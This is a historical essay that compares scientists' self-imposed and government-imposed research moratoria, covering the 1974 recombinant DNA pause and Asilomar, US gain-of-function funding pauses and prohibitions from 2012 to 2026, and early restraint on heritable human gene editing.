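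The letter set up no inspections and no register of experiments, so nobody had the job of checking compliance. The technique had also become so easy that Berg later compared it to a high-school experiment. The need to get materials from other scientists offered a partial check. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) describes a precedent from 1972. Andrew Lewis, a government scientist, had made hybrids of SV40 and a human virus, and his superiors agreed that he should limit who received samples. Laboratories also requested plasmids from one another, so someone who planned a forbidden experiment might have had to ask one of the letter's signers for help.

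Funders applied little direct pressure. On the day Berg presented the letter to the press, the director of the NIH promised prompt action on its recommendations. A researcher could have guessed that a breach would put a grant at risk, but Grace finds that no one enforced the moratorium. *Science*, *Nature* and the Academy's own journal all printed the letter, so few people in the field could have missed it. Scientists get credit by publishing, so they would have gained little from a secret experiment unless they later admitted when they had done it or concealed the date.

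The 1977 breach of the NIH guidelines at UCSF makes concealment easier to imagine. According to Yi, a postdoctoral researcher copied the rat insulin gene between mid-January and early March using a plasmid that was approved but not yet certified, not knowing that it needed both. The group learned of the mistake on 4 February but kept analysing the clones and destroyed them only later. Its paper in *Science* described work with a different plasmid. The group had finished only three weeks after the NIH certified that second plasmid, which raised suspicion that the experiment had not happened as described. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that a Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. A writer who spent three months in Boyer's laboratory at the time found that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

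The other well-documented breach is Martin Cline's gene therapy attempt in 1980. The penalties he received reduced his chances of getting new NIH grants for the next three years, according to LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH advisory committee and wrote the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir.

Both men broke rules tied to funding, and a breach in 1974 would have been easier to hide. The evidence therefore shows only that there were no known violations, not that everyone observed the moratorium. Compliance was probably very high, though. David Baltimore, one of the signers, set aside his own polio experiments. Watson soon regretted signing and called himself a "jackass" for it, but he waited as well.

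### Why scientists complied

Most of the evidence for one common explanation, fear of legislation, dates from Asilomar or later. Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, repeatedly warned the participants that the government would step in if they did nothing. On the last evening, lawyers told them that an injured technician could sue the head of the laboratory. Berg thought that these talks changed the outcome. The talks help to explain why scientists accepted rules in February 1975, but not why they had observed the moratorium since July 1974. Some of this worry was older, since *Science* had already noted that research might be curtailed if the public came to doubt scientists' sense of responsibility.

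Berg recalled that most of his committee thought the experiments carried little or no risk, but that none could say the risk was zero. Many researchers had also come from biochemistry and had little training in handling dangerous microbes. But uncertainty alone might have led each scientist to make an exception for their own work. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that people considered their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack, who had raised the first alarm, admitted that he would probably have found a reason not to worry if he had been using the technique himself.

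The field was also small. Many of the leading figures had been at the Gordon Conference, and the signers were among the most respected people in molecular biology. A younger scientist who defied them risked losing the good opinion of future referees and employers. Martin Rees, a British astronomer who has written about technological risks, suspects that the small size of the field made agreement easier. But the field was growing quickly, and Berg complained that the new method "made it possible for anybody to do anything".

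The moratorium probably held mainly because it was short and did not cover most of the field's experiments. *An Absolute Good?* (2025), an anniversary account in the history magazine *Distillations*, reports that Watson proposed the international meeting partly to limit the delay. Waiting a few months did a laboratory little harm, and anyone who thought the moratorium foolish could soon say so at the meeting.

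Conditions had changed by 1977. The restrictions had no end date, and they now covered the experiment with the greatest commercial promise, which several groups were racing to do. The documented breach at UCSF took place under these conditions. One breach is not enough to prove the explanation. Because the favourable conditions were all present together during the moratorium, we also cannot tell how well any one of them would have worked alone.

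### The dispute in Cambridge and the bills in Congress

Asilomar brought recombinant DNA research to the attention of a wider public, which had played no part in the moratorium. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, warned that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. The city council held a crowded hearing on 23 June, the day the NIH issued its guidelines. According to Distillations, scientists from Harvard, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the NIH tried to explain the research to officials until one in the morning.

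Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium, which it then extended to six months. It also appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The members visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research. They recommended the NIH guidelines, which the council made a city ordinance.

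Scientists imposed the 1974 moratorium on themselves, but outsiders imposed the Cambridge one on them. Yet the Cambridge board, made up of local residents with no stake in the research, came close to the position of the scientists' own advisers. This fits the prediction that outsiders accept the end of a moratorium more readily when they trust the people who assessed the risk. The residents had more credibility as assessors than the researchers did.

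Some of the research moved away. Victor McElheny, a journalist who covered these events, recalls in Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* that the Harvard biologist Thomas Maniatis left to work in a more secure laboratory in New York State. Biogen, founded in 1978, put its first major laboratory in Geneva. Researchers and investors feared that each city and state would write different rules. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill, but the governor vetoed it in 1977 after intense lobbying by biologists.

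Representative Richard Ottinger proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaking the NIH guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted an eleven-member commission, made up mostly of non-scientists, to license laboratories. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced sixteen bills, none of which became law.

Scientists lobbied hard against the bills. Berg told Congress that political control of research would discourage young people from entering the field. McElheny also blames hostility between two committee chairs in the House of Representatives, where Kennedy's legislation died. Meanwhile, the feared accidents had not happened. In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter saying that more than 250 studies had given "no indication of harm to humans or the environment", but he never published it.

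Berg later said he believed that people also lost interest in a ban because they saw the prospect of a new industry, and McElheny agrees that politicians feared losing it to countries such as Japan. If so, the expectation of products was enough, because Kennedy put off action in September 1977 and Genentech, the first company to succeed with the technique, did not announce its first hormone until December.

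### Insulin and the patent

Recombinant DNA was seen as a possible source of medicines before the moratorium began. On 20 May 1974 McElheny reported in the *New York Times* that bacteria carrying animal or human genes might produce large supplies of insulin for diabetics. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, said the method might transform how the drug industry made such substances. Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patents, read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent. Cohen submitted the invention to the university on 24 June, a month before the Berg letter, which he signed, appeared. Stanford filed the application in November, during the moratorium.

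Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign papers giving up any claim to be inventors. In February 1975 Reimers recorded a discussion of how it looked for Stanford to seek a patent while its scientists advised everyone else to "go slow". Berg worried that publicity about the patent might derail the talks on safety. According to Yi, most researchers did not learn of the patent application before or during Asilomar.

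There is little sign that these prospects shortened or sustained the moratorium. Stanford filed for the patent after the committee had called for the meeting that ended the moratorium. Most of the scientists who held back were waiting to do basic research, and the conference report noted that the technique had no practical application yet. Benefits did help modestly. Berg thought the conference succeeded partly because it discussed the science along with the risks. He said a meeting about risks alone would have bored people, and many would not have come.

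Commercial hopes had far more effect on the rules that followed. In its first decision, in March 1975, the US patent office accepted most of Stanford's claims to the method. The following year Boyer and Robert Swanson, a young investor, founded Genentech. Boyer's company, Howard Goodman's laboratory at UCSF and Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard competed to copy the human insulin gene. The race increased the reward for being first and the temptation to cut corners, and it gave scientists an argument against regulation. In 1977 David Hogness, who had signed the Berg letter, warned that a costly bureaucracy would hold back medical benefits, and cited a "verified and increasing shortage" of insulin.

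But the same prize led Genentech to find a permitted way around the restriction. The guidelines required a P4 laboratory for copying the natural human gene, largely because pieces of human or animal DNA might contain hidden viruses. Boyer did not want to work in one, so in February 1977 he arranged for chemists at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles to build the gene from its chemical components. The guidelines did not restrict such an artificial gene. Arthur Riggs, one of the chemists, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". They tried the method first on somatostatin, a smaller hormone, and produced insulin in September 1978. Yi argues that without Asilomar someone else might have won.

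The synthetic gene is the clearest case here of a substitute that made restraint easier, because it led to the same product as the restricted experiment. Companies generally followed the NIH guidelines, although they were not bound by them. Berg explained that people living near the laboratories would have picketed a firm that ignored the rules, and that secure buildings cost less than being closed down. Insiders therefore had something valuable to lose, as the model of defection requires. The promise of new medicines encouraged compliance when a breach would have put them at risk, but undermined it when a breach might have brought them sooner.

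The NIH began to relax the guidelines in late 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. Distillations states that the guidelines became voluntary in 1981. But Walters, who had inside knowledge of the process, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that some of the Asilomar organisers proposed a voluntary code, and that the NIH instead kept the rules mandatory and loosened them further. By about 1982, little was left except some oversight by local institutions.

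Yi, drawing on the historian Susan Wright, attributes the relaxation partly to the political momentum behind deregulation and private ownership of research. Walters points out that several industrial countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, and gives more weight to laboratory experience. Biologists had discovered, for example, that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria were unlikely to make a harmful product from a stray animal gene. The Asilomar report had proposed starting with strict standards and loosening them as knowledge improved. The safety evidence would probably have led to looser rules in any case, but the commercial race gave scientists and politicians a reason to want them quickly. Walters estimates that Asilomar and what followed set the research back by two or three years at most.

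### Critics and defenders

Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist who published a history of the controversy in 1982, objected to the limits that the organisers set on discussion at Asilomar. The organisers considered the hazards of experiments that scientists wanted to do, but ignored commercial uses. Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of human genetic engineering and weapons. Most participants came from fields that stood to gain from the research, and none represented environmental interests. Krimsky thought that the organisers feared losing control of the issue. They considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but did not invite him after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should direct research.

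Wright found similar complaints in the public hearing on the NIH guidelines. Some speakers thought the experiments were spreading faster than knowledge of their risks, some worried that the rules would not cover private companies, and others wanted more public representation. The NIH nonetheless issued guidelines much like those its scientific advisers had recommended.

Yi's main criticism concerns ownership. He calls the moratorium's intention laudable, but argues that the moratorium failed to deal with the commercial motives emerging at the time and that pioneers of the field lost out as a result. Mertz gave up an experiment that might have made her the first person to clone a gene, while Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors. Her case suggests that a laboratory that holds back loses out when rivals can reach the same goal by a route that seems safer. Morrow's case fits the argument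 less well. He did the frog experiment and still received no share of the patent, so his loss came from the way Stanford defined the invention.

Other critics thought the scientists had been too cautious. Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". Cohen said people at Asilomar were afraid to express contrary views, and that he saw only two others vote with him against letting the organisers write the final statement. If he was right, fewer participants were persuaded than the near-unanimous vote suggested.

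Berg said in his defence that the conference had to deal with the disputed experiments because laboratories were already planning them, whereas genetic engineering of people was still far off. He also believed that scientists won public trust by drawing attention to dangers in their own work. He later conceded that "we overestimated the risks", but said that without data it was sensible to be prudent. He had been less sure in 1977, when a television interviewer asked whether he regretted speaking out and he replied that he did not know what he would do if he had to decide again.

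Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, side with Berg. They argue that the guidelines began four decades of successful self-regulation, which they credit to scientists' willingness to pause exciting work and to talk with other disciplines, the press and the public. The term "self-regulation" needs some qualification, because compliance depended on goodwill alone for seven months. Scientists wrote most of the rules, but the NIH could withhold money from people who ignored them, according to the National Library of Medicine.

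No one knows whether the precautions would have worked against a serious hazard, because the organisms turned out to be close to harmless. Grace reports one reason to doubt that they would have. The Harvard geneticist George Church and his colleagues later tested the kind of weakened bacteria that biological containment relied on, and found that the bacteria could survive by feeding on the remains of ordinary *E. coli*.

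Anniversary accounts in 2025 did not settle the argument. Baltimore told Distillations that "things would have been a lot worse had we not done what we did". Luis Campos, the historian who organised an anniversary meeting at Asilomar, valued the example of scientists reaching a decision even though they disagreed, lacked evidence and sometimes changed their minds. Yi was more concerned with what the scientists left out of that decision, above all who would own the technique once the experiments resumed.

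## Pauses on gain-of-function research, 2012 to 2026

The recombinant DNA rules loosened within a few years of Asilomar, but restraint on gain-of-function research has tightened. It began in 2012, when flu researchers promised to stop some of their own experiments for 60 days. By 2026 the US government was refusing to fund a broad class of experiments on pathogens of every kind. Scientists ended the first pause themselves but had much less say over the later ones.

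| Restraint | Who imposed it | Work it covered | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu researchers' pause, January 2012 | 39 researchers | Making H5N1 bird flu spread more easily among mammals | The researchers ended it after a year |
| Funding pause, October 2014 | The White House | Making influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible | A review framework replaced it in December 2017 |
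| Suspension of projects, May 2025 | The president | "Dangerous" gain-of-function research on any infectious agent or toxin | New agency rules and a review board must be in place |
| Funding prohibition, July 2026 | The White House | Seven outcomes, in any biological agent, that could seriously harm society | No end date |

### The flu researchers' pause

In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on research open to misuse, examined two unpublished papers on the H5N1 flu virus. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. Both research teams had produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. The board could not prevent publication, but it advised the journals to leave out details that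 could help someone misuse the work (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

The leaders of the two studies and 37 colleagues announced their pause in January 2012. They agreed not to create H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and not to experiment with the live viruses that already spread among ferrets. They defended the research as safe and important, and said they were responding to an "intense public debate". *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* (Shinomiya, Minari and colleagues, 2022) describes the pause as an attempt to win public understanding.

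Berg's committee had called for the 1974 moratorium so that a hazard could be evaluated. The flu researchers, by contrast, had already decided that their work was worth the risk and wanted time to explain its benefits. During the pause, researchers in the field published arguments that the suspended work was urgent.

A World Health Organization meeting in February concluded that 60 days was too short to resolve the questions. In March the NSABB considered revised versions of both papers and reversed its advice, voting unanimously to publish one in full and by 12 to 6 to publish the other. That month the US government also introduced a general review of federally funded research that others might misuse, covering 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of experimental effect.

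In December the NIH held an international workshop on draft rules for funding H5N1 experiments. The researchers cited the workshop when they ended the pause in January 2013, a year after announcing it. The 39 original signers, joined by one more, said that scientists with approval from their governments and institutions had "a public health responsibility to resume this important work". They argued that a virus able to spread among mammals might emerge in nature, so the benefits of studying one outweighed the risks.

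Simon Wain-Hobson, an HIV researcher at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, objected in *Nature* that the researchers who wanted to do the experiments had themselves decided that the work could resume, and that their decision did not reflect the views of funders, governments or international organisations. He also asked who would be responsible if a virus escaped and caused an outbreak, and whether scientists should be making microbes more dangerous at all.

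The World Health Organization, the NSABB and the NIH had all held meetings during the year, so the researchers could reply that they had not acted alone. But Shinomiya and colleagues suggest that the December workshop presented the research in its most favourable light, and the timing supports Wain-Hobson, because the researchers declared the pause over about a month before the funding rules they cited were final. The US government issued the final rules on 21 February, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

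Those rules set seven conditions for funding an experiment that would make H5N1 transmissible among mammals. For example, the virus had to be able to evolve naturally, and there had to be no safer way to answer the same question. Epstein calls the first requirement the "No Blue Sky" principle. Studying a virus that would never arise outside a laboratory offers little protection, and any outbreak it caused would probably start in a laboratory. Officials above the funding agency had to approve each proposal. Flu researchers in the United States could resume work, but they no longer decided for themselves which experiments were acceptable.

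### The laboratory accidents of 2014 and the funding pause

In June 2014 about 75 employees of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, may have been exposed to live anthrax because a laboratory had not fully inactivated its samples. In July workers found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a government laboratory on the NIH campus. Only two laboratories in the world are officially allowed to keep that virus. In a third case, H5N1 contaminated a sample of a milder bird flu that one government laboratory sent to another.

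None of these accidents involved gain-of-function research, but they mattered because its supporters relied on the promise of good containment, and even the country's leading laboratories had now made elementary mistakes. The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, urged colleagues to curtail the creation of potential pandemic viruses until there was an objective assessment of the risks and a comparison with safer methods. Scientists for Science, whose members included the leaders of both ferret studies, answered that such research "can be performed safely and is essential".

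The White House announced the funding pause on 17 October 2014. It covered projects that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible among mammals by the respiratory route. It applied to every federal agency, although only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the NIH's parent department, had funded the disputed flu studies. Epstein points out that the exemption for urgently necessary research was narrow, because necessary projects that could wait did not qualify.

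This risk-management moratorium had a much more demanding exit condition than the flu researchers' pause. It would last until a "robust and broad deliberative process" produced a new government policy. The National Academies held public symposia in December 2014 and March 2016. Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, wrote a risk-benefit analysis of about 1,000 pages. The draft came out shortly before Christmas 2015. Outsiders had little time to study it before a meeting in January, so the NIH invited further comments.

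In its May 2016 recommendations, the NSABB found that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried enough risk to need extra oversight. It also concluded that some studies should not go ahead because their potential benefits did not justify the risks. The White House issued guidance in January 2017, and HHS adopted a review framework that December, which allowed it to resume funding.

The pause lasted more than three years and ended when its original exit condition was met, so by that standard it succeeded. Legally, it ended only for HHS, because it stayed in force for any department without its own review framework and only HHS ever adopted one.

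### Four reviews in seven years

The 2017 framework dropped the list of three viruses. It required a special review for any project likely to create a pathogen that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. It exempted vaccine production and the surveillance of natural viruses.

HHS reviewed only four proposals in the next seven years. The first two had been frozen since the funding pause, and HHS approved both in 2018 after changes to reduce the risks and increase the benefits. It funded the third without its riskier part and rejected the fourth in 2024. Epstein reports that the small number surprised people who had helped write the policy.

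Epstein compares the low count with a survey of biosafety professionals, in which 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Several respondents may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. Otherwise, most of the research that the framework was supposed to cover was escaping review. Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring. Critics saw the low count as a reason to broaden the rule.

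### COVID-19 and the 2024 policy

The COVID-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, a city with a leading coronavirus research institute. The NIH had helped fund research there on altered bat viruses. NIH officials had decided that the 2014 pause did not apply to the grant, and when they renewed it, they decided that it did not need review under the 2017 framework. Both times they required the work to stop if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original.

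The NIH has said that the viruses in this project were too different from the pandemic virus to have been its source. Many virologists think that the pandemic virus passed from animals to people at a market, but according to Epstein there is still no definitive evidence for either a market or a laboratory origin. The political damage occurred regardless of the virus's origin. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul insisted that the NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH's infectious disease institute, denied it. Paul meant any research that made a virus more dangerous, while Fauci meant research that required review under the framework. Officials had narrowed the definition to avoid hindering harmless work, but it now looked to many outsiders like an excuse.

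In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy. The pandemic and the Wuhan research had prompted it, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), but it was narrower than a proposal from the year before. It still applied only to government-funded research. The Dispatch reported that it covered work on extinct viruses such as the 1918 flu but did not require review for research aimed at countermeasures, such as tests of antiviral drugs. Scientists who broke the rules could lose their eligibility for federal money.

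Both sides in the scientific dispute were fairly satisfied with the policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter controls, gave it an A minus, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times*. His main complaint was that the government would not tell the public much about the research it reviewed. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had warned against impeding useful virus research, was also broadly positive. Epstein has since pointed out a serious gap in the policy, which left out the "No Blue Sky" principle.

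Institutions had prepared to follow this compromise policy from 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement, so nobody found out how well the compromise would work.

### The suspension of 2025

The order required agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was in place. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for such research and told grant holders to identify work they might have to halt (*Implementation Update*, 2025). A second notice followed on 18 June. The University of Maine explained to its researchers that, under this notice, NIH would terminate projects in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and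 suspend all the others.

Lipsitch gave the order cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, but other experts feared that its vague wording would stop useful, low-risk studies. The Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that 40 projects were suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. The suspension also stopped some antibody studies that did not directly involve a pathogen. The pauses of 2012 and 2014 had concentrated on respiratory viruses that might start a pandemic, and few people had thought of tuberculosis research as part of the dispute.

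### The prohibition of July 2026

The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the White House released it on 28 July. In it, the United States Government (2026) prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes:

1. Making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules.
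2. Weakening useful immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine against it.
3. Making the agent resistant to useful treatments or harder to detect.
4. Making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate.
5. Changing the species or tissues that the agent can infect.
6. Making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent.
7. Creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

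An experiment is prohibited only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or heavy losses in agriculture. A project that merely has the potential to produce one of the seven outcomes needs approval from a new review board that will serve every federal agency. Applicants must show the board how they will change the experiment to keep it from being prohibited.

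Much of this list had already appeared in an influential US report written after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The report named seven classes of experiment that called for special attention, including those that would make a pathogen more transmissible, change the species it infects or defeat a vaccine. For two decades, officials examined proposals for such experiments more closely. The 2026 policy made most of the same categories grounds for refusing funding.

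The penalties are also much heavier than in 2012, when a flu researcher who broke the pause mainly risked the anger of colleagues. Violators can now lose their current funding and be barred from new federal life sciences funding for up to five years, and the government may also hold their employers responsible. Scientists must declare in writing whether their work could fall under the policy, and the board may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year. A researcher who unexpectedly gets a prohibited result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

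Privately funded research remains legal, and according to the policy, only new legislation could stop all such research in the United States. But institutions that take federal money for the life sciences must report relevant privately funded projects every year, and an institution without federal money that ignores the policy may hurt its chances of getting any later. Few other governments have comparable controls. Shinomiya and colleagues cite a 2021 index in which 94 percent of countries had no national oversight of research that others could misuse.

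Jay Bhattacharya, the NIH's director, defended the policy as the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives. He also promised stronger enforcement and more transparency in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In a newspaper article quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), he argued that some categories of research are "too risky to pursue".

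Few scientists outside the government were as pleased. Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gronvall thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research in general. Some scientists complained that they could not tell in advance whether an experiment would break the rules. Researchers had made a similar objection to the earlier policies, and Epstein had answered that a rule meant to prevent a dangerous experiment has to rely on predictions, because nobody can wait for the result. His answer applies here too, but prediction is harder when the rule covers every pathogen and such a wide range of harms.

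Under the new policy, suspended projects were to stay on hold until agencies had issued their own guidance and set up the review board, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Counting from the date on the policy, the board was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, though another passage allows agencies 180 days for the guidance, which would extend that deadline to January 2027. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still listed the projects as paused. The suspension would continue past the deadlines if either the guidance or the board were not in place.

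In August 2026 the NIH also published a draft biosafety policy to replace the recombinant DNA guidelines that it had first issued in 1976.

### What scientists would lose

Defenders of gain-of-function research usually promise earlier warning of pandemics and better vaccines, as Fouchier and his colleagues did during the 2012 pause. Scientists for Science added that nobody can weigh the benefits accurately beforehand, because the most valuable results are often unexpected. This is a fair description of basic research, but the same argument could justify almost any experiment.

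Critics made similar claims about the 2026 policy. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) warned that it would "impede our ability as a nation to address infectious disease threats". ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead. Other specialists told Infection Control Today in *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

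The government replies that the policy allows the development of essential medical products and countermeasures. That protects a company making a vaccine, but it helps a tuberculosis researcher less if their study of drug resistance only might lead to a treatment one day, because making a pathogen resistant is one of the seven outcomes. Whether such a study could continue would depend on how the board judged the possible harm to society.

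Critics of the research dispute its benefits. In December 2013, 56 scientists wrote to the president of the European Commission to ask for a proper assessment of risks and benefits. They saw little evidence that altered viruses helped to evaluate drugs. They had learned from HIV, which mutates quickly, as flu does, that only clinical trials could show whether an antiviral drug worked. In a flu pandemic, doctors would have to hope that an existing drug worked, because a new one would take years to reach patients.

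At the National Academies' symposium in December 2014, David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, argued that gain-of-function researchers could probably learn much of what they wanted to know in other ways, so they should explain which facts only a high-risk experiment could supply. The argument returned in 2015, when researchers altered a SARS-like virus to test whether bat coronaviruses could infect human cells. Peter Daszak, whose organisation took part in the work, said the experiment helped to show which viruses deserved priority. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, replied that the work's only effect was to create "a new, non-natural risk" in a laboratory.

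Shinomiya and colleagues found no evidence that gain-of-function research had predicted the strain that caused the COVID-19 epidemic or helped anyone choose a strain for vaccines. They list what did help against the disease: genetic sequencing, rapid tests, mathematical models of its spread, better hospital treatment, public health measures and vaccines. Companies designed the most successful vaccines from the virus's published genetic sequence, using technology that had taken decades to develop.

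This argument is stronger about vaccines than about early warning. The COVID-19 vaccines showed that companies can respond quickly once they have a new virus's sequence, without having studied an enhanced version first. But sequencing a virus that already infects people does not reveal which animal virus will cause the next pandemic, which is what Daszak and the flu researchers hoped to learn. Shinomiya and colleagues also admit that the research had only a short time to prove useful, since little more than two years passed between the end of the funding pause and the pandemic. It has had longer since then, but its defenders still argue mainly from what it might achieve.

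### Why restraint hardened as scientists' support fell

People grew less worried about recombinant DNA in the 1970s because the accidents they feared did not occur. Gain-of-function research came to seem more dangerous after the 2014 accidents and again after the pandemic. The accidents involved other work, and nobody has established that research caused the pandemic, but both made it easier for outsiders to imagine an escape from a laboratory. Neither gave researchers a new reason to doubt their own experiments, so researchers and outsiders came to disagree more.

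Scientists had also lost some credibility. The flu researchers decided for themselves when their pause had achieved its purpose. Officials then wrote a framework that led to four reviews in seven years, and ruled that it did not cover the most controversial grant. Each of these decisions may have been defensible, but together they gave outsiders little reason to trust experts with the next one, as the theory of trusted assessors would predict.

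As the pauses covered more research, they affected people who had never accepted the case for them. The 39 signers gave up one type of experiment on one virus, for a period they expected to be short. In 2025 the government suspended tuberculosis projects and gave their leaders no date for resuming. These researchers had not started the controversy, and they had more to lose than the flu researchers and less reason to believe that waiting would make anyone safer.

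The leading flu researchers did not change their minds about restraint. They had defended their experiments from the first day of the pause, which was partly an attempt to avoid something worse. The change among scientists who wanted good regulation is more telling. Lipsitch and Gronvall, who had often taken opposite sides on how much control was needed, both welcomed the 2024 policy and criticised its replacement, though two people are a small sample.

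Relations between scientists and the government had also worsened for other reasons. The NIH terminated more than 2,500 grants worth at least $3.2 billion between March and June 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*, though courts later ordered it to reverse some of the cuts. Researchers who had just seen colleagues lose funding were unlikely to expect officials to interpret a vague prohibition generously.

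None of this made a prohibition inevitable. In May 2024, critics and defenders of the research nearly agreed on a system of review. A new administration replaced that system the day before institutions were due to start using it. If the election had gone differently, the restraint might have become routine regulation, as the recombinant DNA rules did.

### Whether the public saw safer substitutes

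US policy has taken safer methods into account since 2013, when the H5N1 funding rules required that no less risky approach could answer the same question. The 2017 framework kept that test. But applicants and officials applied it one proposal at a time, and under the 2024 policy the government still planned to publish little about the research it reviewed. It would have been hard for the public to learn which experiments had been replaced by safer ones, or what the safer ones had shown.

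The 2026 policy omits the test. Applicants must alter a risky experiment until it no longer threatens to produce a prohibited outcome, and the board must report on its recommendations every year. Those reports could show how scientists are getting useful results by safer means, if the board chooses to include that detail. When Bhattacharya announced the policy, he justified it by the danger of the research and named no alternative method.

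The COVID-19 vaccines were a highly visible alternative to gain-of-function research. Billions of people received them, and developing them did not depend on making a virus more dangerous. Shinomiya and colleagues drew this comparison in a scientific journal, but officials did not use it in their case for the 2026 policy, so there is little evidence on whether a well-publicised substitute would have made the public more patient with a pause or researchers more willing to accept one.

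The government has since restricted one of the alternatives, searching for new viruses in wildlife. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that the NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases in October 2026 but barred it from this work, and that researchers consider the ban at odds with the network's mission. In 2016, the NSABB had listed sampling and sequencing natural viruses among the activities that would generally not need extra review.

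## The restraint on heritable gene editing, 2015 to 2026

Unlike with gain-of-function research, some governments restricted heritable gene editing before scientists called for restraint. Scientists added their own appeals from 2015. They broadly agreed that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but they never settled on one moratorium with a common scope, length and exit condition. The restraint has been a professional norm that successive groups restated in different words.

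### The first appeals, 2015 to 2017

By March 2015 biologists feared that somebody would soon use CRISPR to make a gene-edited baby. Tetsuya Ishii, a Japanese bioethicist quoted in Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists* (2015), doubted that existing rules would prevent it. China prohibited editing embryos' genes but had failed to eliminate unauthorised stem-cell clinics. In the United States, people had found ways around similar restrictions. That month the first group of scientists published its appeal to "strongly discourage" clinical attempts.

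In April a team led by Junjiu Huang at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou reported the first edited human embryos. The embryos could never have become babies, because two sperm had fertilised each egg, but experts still disagreed about whether the work was ethical (Reardon, 2015, *Ethics of Embryo Editing Paper Divides Scientists*). *Nature* and *Science* had both rejected the paper, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025). Jennifer Doudna, one of the inventors of CRISPR editing, thought that researchers still had much to learn from mice and monkeys. George Daley, a stem cell biologist at Harvard, pointed out that Huang had respected the 14-day limit on embryo research. Qiu Renzong, a leading Chinese bioethicist, held that laboratories could edit embryos for research but that nobody should create a child from one,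 a position that most later groups also took.

The organisers of an international summit in Washington took much the same position that December. They supported laboratory research but thought it would be "irresponsible" to go further until scientists knew more about safety and there was "broad societal consensus". Experiments can help to answer the safety questions, but consensus depends on people who may object to heritable editing whatever the experiments show.

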